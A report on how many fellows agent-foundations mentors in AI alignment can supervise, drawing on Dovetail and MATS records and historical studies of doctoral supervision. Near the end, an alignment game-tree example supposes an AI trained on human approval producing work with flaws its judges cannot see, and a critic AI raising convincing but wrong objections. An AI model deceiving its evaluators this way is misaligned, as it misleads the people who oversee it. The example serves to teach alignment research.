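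The limit of fewer than four may reflect Altair's own skill and experience more than the subject itself. Altair described the lack of papers as partly a matter of skill and admitted to having produced no research result in three years. Altair also noted that a professor with an established laboratory can more easily break off small projects for students. Demski or Kosoy, who have far more experience, might follow four lines of work without trouble. But most potential new mentors are closer to Altair's position than to theirs.

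The fellows supported each other in ways that took little of Altair's time. Altair had invited some outside researchers to a shared chat server, and the fellows used it so much that Altair stopped following every conversation. They also arranged their own meetings to read papers and textbooks together.

### Dovetail with two mentors

By the next round Dovetail had a second mentor, Alfred Harwood. Dovetail's *Contributors* says that Harwood did a PhD in physics, on feedback in quantum mechanics, and became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024. He was in the first cohort and was probably the collaborator who had continued from the camp. In September 2025, about twenty months after the camp, Dovetail was advertising for fellows whom Altair and Harwood would lead together.

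They planned for a group of four to six others, or two to three per mentor, with two to five meetings a week. Meetings would be most frequent at the start because the research problems take so long to explain. This is more intensive than the standard hour at MATS, with fewer people per mentor than Altair's first group.

The cohort that started in November 2025 was larger, with at least seven fellows, or at least 3.5 per mentor. Dovetail scheduled their closing talks one at a time from the end of January, partly because there were too many for a single day. The fellows' subjects were still varied. One fellow asked when an agent's preferences can be written as a reward to be maximised. Another asked which agents a machine with finite memory can imitate. A third was writing an introduction to computational mechanics, the study of the patterns in a random process that help to predict it. But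 several projects now shared a theme, the world model, which is whatever an agent contains that represents its surroundings.

One of these projects produced a result in under three months. Dovetail's 2025 advertisement had suggested adapting a theorem by Richens and colleagues, which shows that an agent able to achieve every goal in a certain set must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. Santiago Cifuentes joined that November, and by 31 January he was ready to present extensions of the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can only partly see. The first cohort had spent the same length of time mostly learning the background. Cifuentes may simply have been better prepared, but an existing theorem supplies definitions, a method of proof and a clear test of success, so the mentor does not have to help invent them.

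Dovetail moved further in this direction for its summer 2026 fellowship, offering applicants one-page descriptions of problems that already had a fairly clear mathematical form. It had previously warned that ten weeks seemed too short to get results, but now said this only about "big results".

Learning the background still takes up much of a fellowship. A notice carried by the Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) invited strong mathematicians to apply whether or not they had worked on AI safety. If they need the usual six weeks of preparation, they have four of the ten weeks left for research. The funding required everyone to finish by mid-August. A fellow who stays for a year gets 46 weeks of research from the same six weeks of teaching, so a mentor's teaching leads to more research when a fellowship is extended than when another newcomer is added.

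### Separate visions and shared projects

Nate Soares of MIRI has offered a more general reason why theorists might find it hard to guide many people. In Soares's terms, alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Soares observed that each new researcher able to lead original work sets off in a new direction. For instance, Soares saw no overlap between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, and thought that John Wentworth's arrival had not really sped up either of them.

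Soares's explanation is that the space of possible approaches is enormous, that people need an intuition to make headway in it, and that two people with strong intuitions are unlikely to have the same one. In a deliberately crude model, Soares supposed that every approach would succeed after its originator had worked on it for 30 years. Adding originators would then not bring success any sooner than 30 years after the first one started. Soares allowed that a leader sometimes finds one or two people who see things the same way, and guessed that with such partners and good practical support a leader might go about twice as fast. Soares had also tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and all had failed.

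This argument applies to people who can already lead research, and most fellows cannot. A commenter on Soares's post pointed out that young researchers in a new field usually begin by following its founders and adding details to their models. Fellows who do that can share a mentor's problem, vocabulary and half-finished proofs. But theory programmes look for people with ideas of their own. MATS lists research independence among the essential traits for its theory track, and the most independent applicants are the most likely to want a separate project.

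A mentor can guide more fellows when they share projects. Suppose a mentor has 8 hours a week, roughly the MATS average. Each fellow needs 1 hour of individual attention, and the mentor needs another p hours per project to follow its technical content. Guiding n fellows then takes n(1 + p) hours if each has a separate project, and n + p hours if they all share one. If p is 2 hours, the mentor can guide two fellows on separate projects, four on two projects, or six on one. If p is only half an hour, the mentor can guide five on separate projects.

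The values are guesses, but p is plausibly smaller in experimental work. A mentor can often judge a week's progress from a few graphs, and a fellow can see from a failed experiment that something is wrong without the mentor's help. Experimental projects also tend to be better defined when they start. In the megastream, dozens of researchers pitch projects at the start, fellows have about a week to test them, and work begins in the second week. Project members may then meet daily without a mentor. In Demski's theory stream, he and the fellows aim to settle on a topic by the second week. According to MATS, another theory mentor expects to spend the first few weeks finding projects with the fellows.

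Theory groups that share a framework need less of each mentor's time. At ARC, a typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with others or learning about their colleagues' research. According to a May 2026 description by MATS, a stream on singular learning theory met weekly as a team with both mentors, but each fellow had an individual meeting only every other week. That stream also ran experiments, so it isn't a pure test of theory supervision. Still, fellows in both groups can apparently get from colleagues part of what Altair had to provide alone.

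A shared project also has drawbacks. A proof does not always divide into parts, so three fellows may end up waiting for the same lemma. If the central definition is wrong, they all lose their work. Fellows also get less practice in choosing problems, which is much of what they came to learn. Some mentors think people do their best research on questions they picked themselves. Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher, refuses to assign directions for this reason, but does ask that projects draw on a common method. Teaching that isn't tied to a project, such as John Wentworth's group exercises, avoids some of these problems but does not replace guidance on a fellow's own research.

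Two or three fellows on separate projects is a reasonable estimate for one mentor in agent foundations as it now works. Altair struggled with four half-time fellows, and Dovetail then planned for two or three per mentor. At that rate, the 2 to 8 available senior theorists could guide 4 to 24 fellows at a time. Shared projects might double the number, but only where a mentor has a question clear enough for several people to work on.

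## Interviews and admission figures: what the shortage does to fellowships

Far more than 24 people want to do theoretical work on AI safety. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 687 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 chose Theory as one of their research tracks. Many of them were presumably interested in other kinds of theory, but agent foundations had room for fewer than a twentieth of the 687.

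### What employers told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and wrote an analysis of the interviews. The interviewees worked at AI companies, safety organisations, think tanks, government bodies and foundations, and most led a team or programme or had founded an organisation. His main finding was that many talented juniors were entering the field but technical organisations had too few senior people to supervise them. Money alone did not help, because each senior researcher could guide only a few juniors well.

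According to MATS, an organisation that cannot spare the time to train juniors hires people who need little guidance, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. It also needs to avoid bad hires, so it relies more on having worked with a candidate before, or on a strong recommendation from a known researcher, than on degrees, interviews or publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

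Newcomers need a recommendation to get a supervised job, but they need supervision to get a recommendation. A fellowship can provide both. Agent foundations has few fellowship places, and someone who doesn't get one may find nobody else able to vouch for them.

Some interviewees wanted mentors to give every fellow a structured evaluation at the end, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take a mentor little time. Others wanted longer trials, because three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would test four or five times as many people but produce less research. In agent foundations, four weeks would be too short even to learn the background.

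Not every organisation fitted the pattern. Some large ones could have supervised more juniors, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

The interviews are weak evidence about theory in particular. Teichman summarised impressions and did not count how many interviewees agreed with each point. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and most did technical work other than theory. Agent foundations accounts for about 1 per cent of technical staff in the field, so probably few or none of the 23 interviewees worked in it. MATS also exists to relieve a shortage of researchers, and it asked for donations at the end of its report. But a programme that mainly trains juniors has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is for organisations to absorb them.

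### The number of fellows in 2026

According to an April 2026 review of studies of the field's workforce, research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. That is three or four for every full-time technical researcher in McAleese's 2025 count, though some fellows may work on policy. Many programmes accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, yet several took fewer people than they had room for. They may have lacked mentors or applicants they considered good enough, and the review does not establish which. The acceptance rates came from the reviewer's unpublished research. Much of the rest of the review drew on MATS, including Teichman's interviews, so it adds little independent evidence that senior researchers are scarce.

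Admission to MATS has also become harder. Ryan Kidd, one of its two executive directors, once put its acceptance rate at about 15 per cent. For summer 2026, MATS made offers to 126 people, or 5.7 per cent of applicants.

Strict selection would do less harm if programmes could reliably identify the best applicants. MATS found that, in three earlier cohorts, the information in applications accounted for only 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. These figures probably understate how well applications predict success, because MATS had already rejected the weakest candidates and has no ratings for them. Even so, there may be little difference between applicants just above the cutoff and those just below it. A programme that turns away 94 per cent of applicants probably rejects many who would have done as well as those it accepts.

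### More would-be mentors than places

MATS's own records seem to contradict the interviews. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept 80. The next summer, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS went ahead with 57 mentors.

To choose among the 87 applicants, MATS listed about 100 possible advisers and invited 30, of whom 12 were available. The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own areas. They scored each applicant from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows that person should have, and stated their confidence and any conflict of interest. The median applicant received four ratings. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average of 7 or more, and added some between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. For returning mentors, it also considered the opinions of their fellows and research managers. It accepted 38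 applicants, or 44 per cent.

Willingness to mentor clearly did not limit the size of this cohort. The number of mentors whom the advisers rated highly was more of a constraint, but a rating below 7 did not necessarily mean that someone would mentor badly. The advisers also judged each applicant's research direction, and MATS chose the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 fellows. A larger programme would have had lower cut-offs, so some of the 49 people MATS rejected were probably good enough.

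Money was the other constraint. In a later appeal for donations, Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that price, MATS would have needed about $5.8 million more to give the 87 applicants all the fellows they asked for. Kidd also described MATS as well funded by Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and announced plans to expand. In 2026, MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* argued that funding was growing faster than the field's capacity to use it. That claim was part of a pitch to potential founders of new organisations, but it fits MATS's decision to run three cohorts a year.

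Even with so many applicants, MATS did not fill the winter cohort. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave those places to other mentors and approached people on its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows, three short of a full cohort. Late changes of plan could easily explain so small a shortfall, but it suggests that MATS did not regard its remaining applicants as interchangeable with those it had accepted. In the comment that gave the 15 per cent acceptance rate, Kidd described mentors as a scarce group with a high barrier to entry.

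The surplus and the interviews are compatible because employers and fellowships need different things from a supervisor. A MATS mentor typically spends a few hours a week with fellows for ten weeks, while MATS covers the costs and provides a research manager. An employer needs someone on its own staff who will guide the same junior researcher for years. Some of the 87 may also have been too inexperienced for an employer to consider senior.

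### Whether the surplus extends to theory

MATS divided the would-be mentors for winter 2024–25 into five tracks. The oversight and control track covered ways to supervise and restrain AI systems, and the evaluations track covered tests of how those systems behave. The figures for applicants add up to 86, one short of the total.

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows | Fellows per accepted mentor |
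|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 | 2.1 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 | 2.6 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 | 1.7 |

Mentors in the agency track, which included agent foundations, received 13 per cent of the fellows. If the track's 15 mentor applicants each asked for the average number of fellows, they wanted about 38 in total and got 10. By this estimate, the track had at least as large a surplus of would-be mentors as the programme as a whole.

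But besides agent foundations, the track included cooperative AI (how AI systems can work with each other and with people), value learning (how a system could learn what people want) and shard theory (an account of how training shapes a system's motives). Only 2 to 8 senior theorists in agent foundations appear to be available as mentors now. Unless that number has fallen sharply since 2024, most of the 15 must have worked on other subjects or had less experience. MATS does not say what the nine rejected applicants worked on, so they might include several usable agent foundations mentors or none.

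The selection process may also have been harder on theorists. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, so a theorist with the usual four ratings probably got at least three of them from people outside the field. Ratings are likely to vary more in a subject without agreed standards. A theorist rated 9 by two advisers and 4 by two others averages 6.5 and misses the cut-off, while one rated 7 by all four gets in. MATS tried to correct for this by paying special attention to specialists' ratings in neglected areas and by choosing some mentors with average ratings between 5 and 7. The agency track's acceptance rate of 40 per cent was only slightly below average, so any disadvantage was small for the track as a whole. MATS added five advisers for the next cohort, including Caspar Oesterheld, who works on decision theory.

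### Theory's share of places since then

MATS has since changed its tracks, so its figures are not consistent over time. In summer 2026, 36 of the 126 people who received offers, or 29 per cent, had chosen the Theory track. This overstates theory's share because applicants could choose several tracks. Empirical, the track for experimental research, had been chosen by 107 of the 126. Only 19 had not chosen it, so at least 17 of the 36 had chosen both, and some of those may have joined experimental streams.

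Judging by the same figures, theory mentors seem to have found more people they wanted than they had room for. In the last stage of admissions, each stream reviews its applicants and ranks those it would consider taking. Of the applicants who reached this stage, 33 per cent in Theory were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 23 per cent in Empirical. But only 48 per cent of the ranked Theory applicants received an offer, compared with 73 per cent of the ranked Empirical applicants.

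MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* reports that Demski's stream alone ranked 13 people. MATS does not publish how many places he had, but if he had three, which is a guess, the other ten had to join the waiting list or go elsewhere. Theorists may also tend to make longer lists, but ARC, the other well-known theory group in that round, ranked only six.

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists about 62 streams for winter 2027. Six are under Theory, down from eight in the autumn. Four of the six are also listed under Empirical, and the other two are ARC's and Richard Ngo's. Demski is not on the list, so unless MATS adds a stream late, it will have none devoted to agent foundations this winter. The two tracks that MATS introduced in autumn 2026 were for biosecurity and founding new organisations.

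Theory's small share may have causes other than the shortage of mentors. Advisers may think experimental research is more useful, and employers certainly hire more people to do it. But Demski's absence has a direct effect regardless of what anyone thinks of the field.

### Selection for closeness to the mentor's work

A mentor with room for two or three fellows has good reason to choose people who already know the subject. MATS built this preference into the score that decided which Empirical track applicants reached the mentors in summer 2026. Research skills made up half of the score. MATS multiplied that half by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the streams they wanted, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. An otherwise perfect applicant from a distant field would therefore have scored 80 per cent. Technical skill made up 35 per cent of the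 score and mathematics was 20 per cent of that, so mathematical ability could contribute at most 7 per cent of the total.

*My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an earlier round from an applicant's perspective. The applicant had helped build a test for removing dangerous knowledge from AI models and had worked on evaluations of AI systems' ability to act autonomously. Mentors asked mostly about those two projects and were much less interested in a survey paper on deception by AI. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to a mentor's interests mattered far more than other experience. This is one person's impression, but it fits the weights in the later scoring system.

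Endorsements also favour people who are already in the field. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 7.2 per cent of the others. Part of this gap arises because the others include people who gave no references, often because they had dropped out or failed early. Excluding them raises the second figure to 8.9 per cent, still less than half the first. Streams ranked 9.7 per cent of applicants who had a referee from a scientific or mathematical department outside AI, so even excellent references from other mathematicians seem to do little for a mathematician who applies.

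Mentors may be persuaded by the experience behind a reference rather than the reference itself, since someone with a referee in AI safety has usually worked in the field and probably has relevant results to show. Among Empirical applicants who reached the last stage, knowing whether they had such a referee was only slightly better than a coin toss for predicting whether a stream would rank them.

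Theory mentors claim to care less about background. MATS tells applicants to the Theory track that proven ability to do hard formal work matters more than their field. For Demski's stream, suitability is roughly "philosophical skill times mathematical skill", so great strength in one can't fully make up for weakness in the other. Someone with only mathematical skill may struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are interesting.

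The central score was a poor guide to which applicants these mentors preferred. Its correlation with Demski's order of preference was 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. At ARC it was −0.52, so the applicants ARC preferred tended to have lower scores. Demski ranked only 13 people and ARC only 6, so both correlations could be largely due to chance.

Dovetail's fellowship shows that a small theory programme can admit outsiders if it has time to teach them the background. A mentor who wants results within ten weeks will be tempted to take someone another theorist has already taught, which brings no one new into the field.

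### From theory to experiments

Some people who cannot get a place in theory presumably do experimental research instead. The job market also encourages this. In the 2025 interviews, organisations mainly wanted "iterators", MATS's term for people who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda. Theorists are more often "connectors", who create new approaches to a problem. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine work.

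Such forecasts have a mixed record. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, an earlier MATS report by yams, Jones and colleagues, drew on interviews with 31 people in 2024 and found no consistent view of what the field would need. MATS had not formally checked that report's conclusions when it published the new one.

Funders of independent researchers showed a similar preference in 2024. They told yams and colleagues that they wanted more proposals in a few promising existing directions, such as those of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new agendas. A theorist who failed to get a fellowship and tried to work alone would therefore have faced the same preference. One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The objection is a good reason not to treat low demand from employers as proof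 that the field needs few theorists, but fellows who need a salary still face that low demand.

No one has published figures on how many people make this move. At least 167 of the 687 applicants who chose Theory in summer 2026 had also chosen Empirical, but some of them may have preferred experiments from the start and added Theory because doing so had no downside. Preferences for particular streams are slightly more informative. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* shows that 40 of the 108 people who accepted places joined their first choice and another 26 their second or third. Of the rest, 24 joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower, and 18 joined one they had not listed, often because they had submitted no list. MATS does not separate these results by track, so we cannot tell from them how many people gave up a theory stream for an experimental one.

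Theorists who apply for experimental work also have to compete on other skills, such as coding. MATS found that in three cohorts, applicants who scored higher on a coding test were more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. A mathematician who codes slowly may therefore lose a place for a reason that has little to do with research ability.

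Those who do get in may find it hard to return to theory. After ten weeks, and perhaps another year on an extension, a fellow has experimental results, experimental collaborators and a recommendation from an experimental researcher, all of which help most in getting another experimental job. Someone who follows that path for five years may become a good mentor, but probably not in agent foundations.

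## Studies of doctoral supervision in mathematics

No alignment programme has tested what happens to fellows when their mentor leaves or takes on more people. The nearest evidence comes from universities, where researchers have followed thousands of doctoral students through their careers. Mathematics is the closest subject to agent foundations, because its students also spend their time on definitions and proofs. Some more recent studies cover physics, chemistry or economics instead.

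### The dismissals of 1933

Students of eminent professors tend to do well, but this may only mean that the best students seek them out. In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) avoided this problem by using a natural experiment, an event that changes some people's circumstances for reasons unrelated to their abilities. In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934, 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors had lost their posts. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 and the University of Berlin 5 of its 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

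Whether a department lost professors depended on their ancestry and politics, not on how promising its students were. Waldinger could therefore compare the change in students' results at the affected departments with the change at the others over the same years. This removes the effects of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen's long-standing strength, and of anything that affected the whole country. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which Waldinger checked against the years before 1933. The loss of supervisors also lasted, because most of the professors emigrated and many chairs stayed empty for years. The states did not want to pay a successor's salary on top of a pension.

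Waldinger rated each professor by how often their articles in leading journals from 1925 to 1932 were cited. A professor with two such articles, cited 10 and 6 times over the next fifty years, scored 16 citations divided by 8 years, or 2. A department's quality was the average score of its professors. The professors who lost their posts averaged 3.71 and those who stayed averaged 0.93, so the 18 per cent of professors whom the government removed accounted for 47 per cent of the citations.

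The sample was 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938. The table gives their average results and the estimated effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments differed.

| Outcome | Average | Effect of better faculty |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
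| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any citations over a lifetime | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is slightly more than half the average, which is very large for a difference between departments that all trained research mathematicians.

The dismissals also left more students for each remaining professor, and this crowding, rather than the loss of quality, could have done the harm. Waldinger could estimate both effects at once because average quality did not always fall where crowding rose. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven professors, but they had lower scores than the rest, so its average quality rose even as its classes became more crowded. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that the results ruled out the loss of numbers, and the resulting higher student-to-teacher ratios, as the explanation for the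 damage.

The study is weaker support for large groups than it first appears. The ratio included all mathematics students in the department, and only about 8 per cent of them went on to a doctorate. Most of the others became schoolteachers. A professor with more students did not necessarily supervise more dissertations, so the study did not test what happens when one mentor goes from three doctoral students to six.

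The quality result is also limited because the score measures a whole department, so it cannot separate the effect of a student's own mentor from that of lecturers, visitors and other students. Strong professors also wrote recommendations and knew people who were hiring, which could have helped their students regardless of training. Students from departments with many Jewish professors may have faced suspicion when they applied for posts under the Nazis, which would have harmed their careers even if their training was just as good. Waldinger got the same results after excluding Jewish students, but that does not rule out a penalty on their non-Jewish classmates.

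Kikuchi and Nakajima (2017), in *Evaluating Professor Value-added*, came closer to isolating the effect of individual mentors. They studied a leading physics programme in Japan, where students whose mentor retires, moves or dies usually stay and continue under somebody else. If mentors differ in how much they help, a change of mentor should speed up some students' progress and slow others'. Progress did vary more among groups of students who had changed mentors. From this extra variation, they estimated that a mentor one standard deviation better adds 0.64 first-author papers in top journals during the doctorate. The effect remained when they gave students no credit for papers written with their mentor, and when they left out retirements, which students could have anticipated.

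Changing mentors did not, on average, help or harm the Japanese students' progress. This makes it less likely that the German students suffered mainly from the interruption. But the Japanese students got a new mentor in a working department, and a single programme in experimental and theoretical physics may not be typical.

### When established scientists lost colleagues

In *Peer effects in science* (2012), Waldinger used the same dismissals to test whether the scientists who stayed in Germany published less after losing strong colleagues. The data covered physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. These scientists were already established, and the colleagues they lost were peers rather than mentors. Neither the number nor the quality of colleagues at their university detectably affected their output, even when the lost colleagues were outstanding.

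In an early version of the study, part of his doctoral thesis *Education and Mobility* (2008), Waldinger estimated that losing a co-author of average quality made a scientist about 12.5 per cent less productive in physics and 16.5 per cent less in chemistry. He found no such effect from losing people who only worked in the same department or the same specialism. The abstract of another version of *Peer Effects in Science* suggests that students differ because young researchers do not yet belong to a professional network outside their university, so they depend more on the people around them.

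If that explanation is right, Garrabrant or Wentworth can probably keep producing theory without an institute as long as they keep their collaborators, but a newcomer without a strong mentor nearby is much worse off. The finding about colleagues does not count against programmes such as AFFINE, where newcomers teach each other, because none of the scientists studied were newcomers.

The scientists who stayed kept up their output, but their departments declined for decades. Waldinger (2012) followed German and Austrian science departments up to 1980 in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, a draft later published in revised form. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, four times the effect of losing 10 per cent of its buildings to Allied bombs. The bombed departments had recovered by 1961, but those that had lost scientists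 were still behind in 1980.

Smaller size explained only part of this. The departments had also begun to hire weaker people, especially after losing their best scientists. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, Waldinger suggested that perhaps the departments could no longer recognise good candidates, or good candidates no longer wanted to come. Agent foundations could suffer from both problems, because recognising a promising theorist takes research taste and a newcomer has less reason to join a field with nobody to learn from. But MIRI's senior theorists could keep working with juniors after they left, and Demski has done so.

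### Mathematicians and the mentors they trained

A field short of mentors needs fellows who will become mentors. Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied this outcome using the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a public record of who supervised whom. Of the 114,666 mathematicians it then covered, they chose the 7,259 who graduated between 1900 and 1960, whose records were the most reliable. They counted how many doctoral students, or protégés, each mathematician trained over a whole career.

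The numbers of protégés per mathematician fitted a mixture of two groups, one averaging about ten and the other about half a protégé. Mathematicians who trained many people also tended to be successful in other ways. Members of the US National Academy of Sciences averaged 14 protégés, compared with 3.1 for the other mathematicians.

To find out whether mentors influenced these numbers, Malmgren and colleagues built 1,000 artificial family trees in which they shuffled students among mentors. They kept each person's graduation year and number of protégés, and swapped only students who had graduated in the same year. Any link between a mentor's record and a student's later record in these trees was therefore chance. A second set of 1,000 also kept the gap in years between mentor and student. The real tree differed from the artificial ones in three ways:

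- Students of mentors who trained only one or two people went on to train 37 per cent more protégés than expected.
- Students whom a mentor with ten or more protégés trained in the first third of that mentor's career went on to train 29 per cent more than expected.
- Students who came to those same prolific mentors in the last third of their careers trained 31 per cent fewer than expected.

The study by Malmgren and colleagues establishes a correlation but does not show that mentoring caused it. They suggested that mentors with few students may give each one more attention and that famous mentors may grow too busy, but they also pointed out that students may sort themselves. Ambitious students might choose a rising mathematician and leave the older, celebrated one to students with less interest in an academic career. Shuffling the tree shows that the pattern is not due to chance, but it does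 not control for differences in talent or ambition between the students of different mentors.

A career total is also a poor measure of how busy a mentor was. Someone who trained ten students for three years each over a thirty-year career had, on average, one at a time, fewer than the two or three per mentor that Dovetail planned for. The records are also self-reported. More than 16,000 people in the database had no recorded mentor, although the analysis left out those not connected to the main tree.

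### Larger groups and larger programmes

Xing, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups*, measured how many students a mentor had at around the same time. They combined a crowd-sourced record of mentors with publication data on about 310,000 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. They defined a student's group as everyone who finished under the same mentor within five years before or after that student, and compared the largest quarter of groups with the smallest quarter in each year.

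Students counted as having "survived" if they trained at least one person within 25 years. Among 1990s graduates, the survival rate was 30 to 40 per cent lower for students from big groups than for those from small ones. However, the survivors from big groups had more students and citations than the survivors from small groups.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 50 of 100 students from small groups survive and train four people each, while 33 of 100 from big groups survive and train five each. Survivors from big groups train more people each, but the small groups produce more new researchers in total, 200 compared with 165. A fellowship that judged its mentors by their most successful former fellows could overrate large streams in the same way.

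Big groups may offer better contacts, or they may drive out all but the toughest students. They may also attract more people who never meant to stay in research. Xing and colleagues tried to account for such differences by matching similar students, but they could match only on recorded characteristics. Their results also varied by field. In chemistry, students from big groups trained more people on average even when the count included those who dropped out, perhaps because chemists need many people in the laboratory. Theorists do not, so the neuroscience and physics results are probably the better guide.

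Evidence from economics doctorates, which also involve a good deal of theory, is more favourable to expansion. In *Dissertation Paths*, Angrist and Diederichs (2025) linked about 8,000 graduates of eight elite American universities to their mentors and later publications. A minority of mentors did most of the supervising. Students published more if their mentor published a lot or did similar research, but writing papers with the mentor made no difference.

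To test whether the prolific mentors caused this success, Angrist and Diederichs compared whole universities instead of individual students. If these mentors merely attract good students from elsewhere in the same university, hiring more of them should not raise the university's average as much. The link was much weaker in this comparison, though some evidence remained that a mentor's own research output helps. This need not contradict Waldinger's much larger effect, because Göttingen lost more than half its mathematicians almost at once, while the number of prolific economists at Princeton and Berkeley varied only somewhat.

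The same study found that a university's total research output grew in proportion to its number of doctoral students, with no sign that larger cohorts did worse. Since larger cohorts are also less selective, the additional students must have done about as well as the rest. But these cohorts had about 20 to 40 economics students, spread over an entire faculty, so a department can take ten more without giving any one professor more than one or two of them.

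### From a doctorate to a three-month fellowship

The best-supported lesson for a fellowship is that newcomers depend on the quality of their mentors. Waldinger therefore recommended concentrating doctoral training in large programmes at a few excellent universities. Applied to agent foundations, that would mean giving more fellows to Demski or Kosoy before recruiting less experienced mentors. But Göttingen before 1933 had 17 professors of mathematics to share its students, while no agent foundations group has more than a few people who could supervise. None of these studies shows how many students one theorist can take before the quality of supervision falls. Altair's trouble with four fellows and the records at MATS are more direct evidence on that question, though still weak.

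Good mentors are also harder to identify in alignment than in mathematics. Waldinger could use fifty years of citations in a mature subject, where mathematicians agreed on what counted as a proof and largely on which results mattered. A programme choosing alignment theorists today has only the opinions of a few advisers. A German student who lost a mentor could still ask another professor to check a theorem, but because alignment is unsettled, a fellow in the same position may find nobody else who can judge whether a definition of an agent is worth keeping.

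The effects would certainly not be the same size in a short fellowship. German students typically took courses for four or five years and then spent about three on a dissertation. A Dovetail fellowship lasts ten weeks, including the time spent learning background material. If three months of mentoring had a twelfth of the effect of three years, one standard deviation of faculty quality would raise the chance of a top publication by about 1 percentage point instead of 13. A programme would need tens of thousands of fellows to detect an effect that small. The true effect could be larger, since a mentor's help in choosing a first problem may matter more than anything in the following two years. It could also be smaller, since a fellow may leave before the mentor knows what help is needed. Extending a fellowship to a year would make it more comparable to a doctorate but would occupy the mentor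 for four times as long.

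## Case reports on structured exercises and general feedback

A year-long fellowship takes many of a senior theorist's hours, so programmes have good reason to look for training that takes fewer. Two people tried to provide it in 2022. John Wentworth trained MATS fellows in groups, using exercises in research skills. Adam Shimi of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran a programme called Refine, in which he gave feedback as a generalist on participants' own ideas. Almost all the evidence on both comes from people who ran or attended them.

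### A six-week course of exercises

Rohan Subramani attended Wentworth's workshops in November and December 2022 and described each day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* (2022). The 24 workshops were held online, four a week for six weeks. Most lasted about an hour and some about two. The weeks covered introductions, experiments, writing, theory, strategy and future plans. According to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*, a profile of another fellow, the cohort then spent two months in Berkeley.

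Some exercises taught general habits. Wentworth set up a toy-car track as a ramp on a table and asked small groups where on the floor to put a cup to catch a metal ball rolled down it, ideally on the first try. In the writing week, each participant chose a mathematical topic slightly beyond their grasp and drafted an explanation. A partner then described what they pictured while reading it, and the writer compared this with what they had meant.

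Three other exercises train people to judge ideas and definitions, the hardest part of a mentor's work to delegate. A group can run all three without a senior theorist present.

### The alignment game tree

Two or three people open a shared document. One lists as many proposals for aligning AI as they can, and the others write objections underneath. The proposer adds a fix below an objection, the critics object to the fix, and so on. Wentworth told groups to cover many proposals rather than follow one to the end.

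A branch might begin with a proposal to train an AI on human approval. A critic objects that the AI would learn to produce work that looks good to its judges, including work with flaws they cannot see. The proposer adds a second AI that points out flaws to the judges. The critic answers that if the same judges trained the second AI, it will have learned to raise convincing objections, whether or not they are right. After several branches, the group looks for recurring failures, which here would be people's inability to check the work. Wentworth calls these taut constraints and thinks researchers should face them directly.

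Subramani found that doing this quickly requires a good memory for existing proposals and their weaknesses, and suggested that newcomers look them up as they go. The group repeated the exercise in week five, after reading the published criticisms that most directly challenged their favourite strategies. tsvibt recommends nearly the same game, called Builder/Breaker, and tells newcomers to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. tsvibt would start with complete proposals, because someone working on one component may not notice that the difficulty has only moved to another.

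The game may also teach people to give up on good ideas. After Wentworth (2022) recommended it in *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas*, a reader worried that researchers drop ideas merely because they lack a guarantee of success. Wentworth replied that a new domain always holds surprises, so a plan that fails at the first surprise will fail in practice. In his view, an objection matters because it represents a whole class of failures, even if the particular example is unlikely. Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, answered that it is very hard to reason correctly without experiments and that the field often rejects ideas for the wrong reasons. Pope's point applies strongly to this game because players can write an objection in a minute and nobody tests it. Groups would benefit from marking which objections they consider fatal and which they could not answer that day.

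### Turning a concept into a definition

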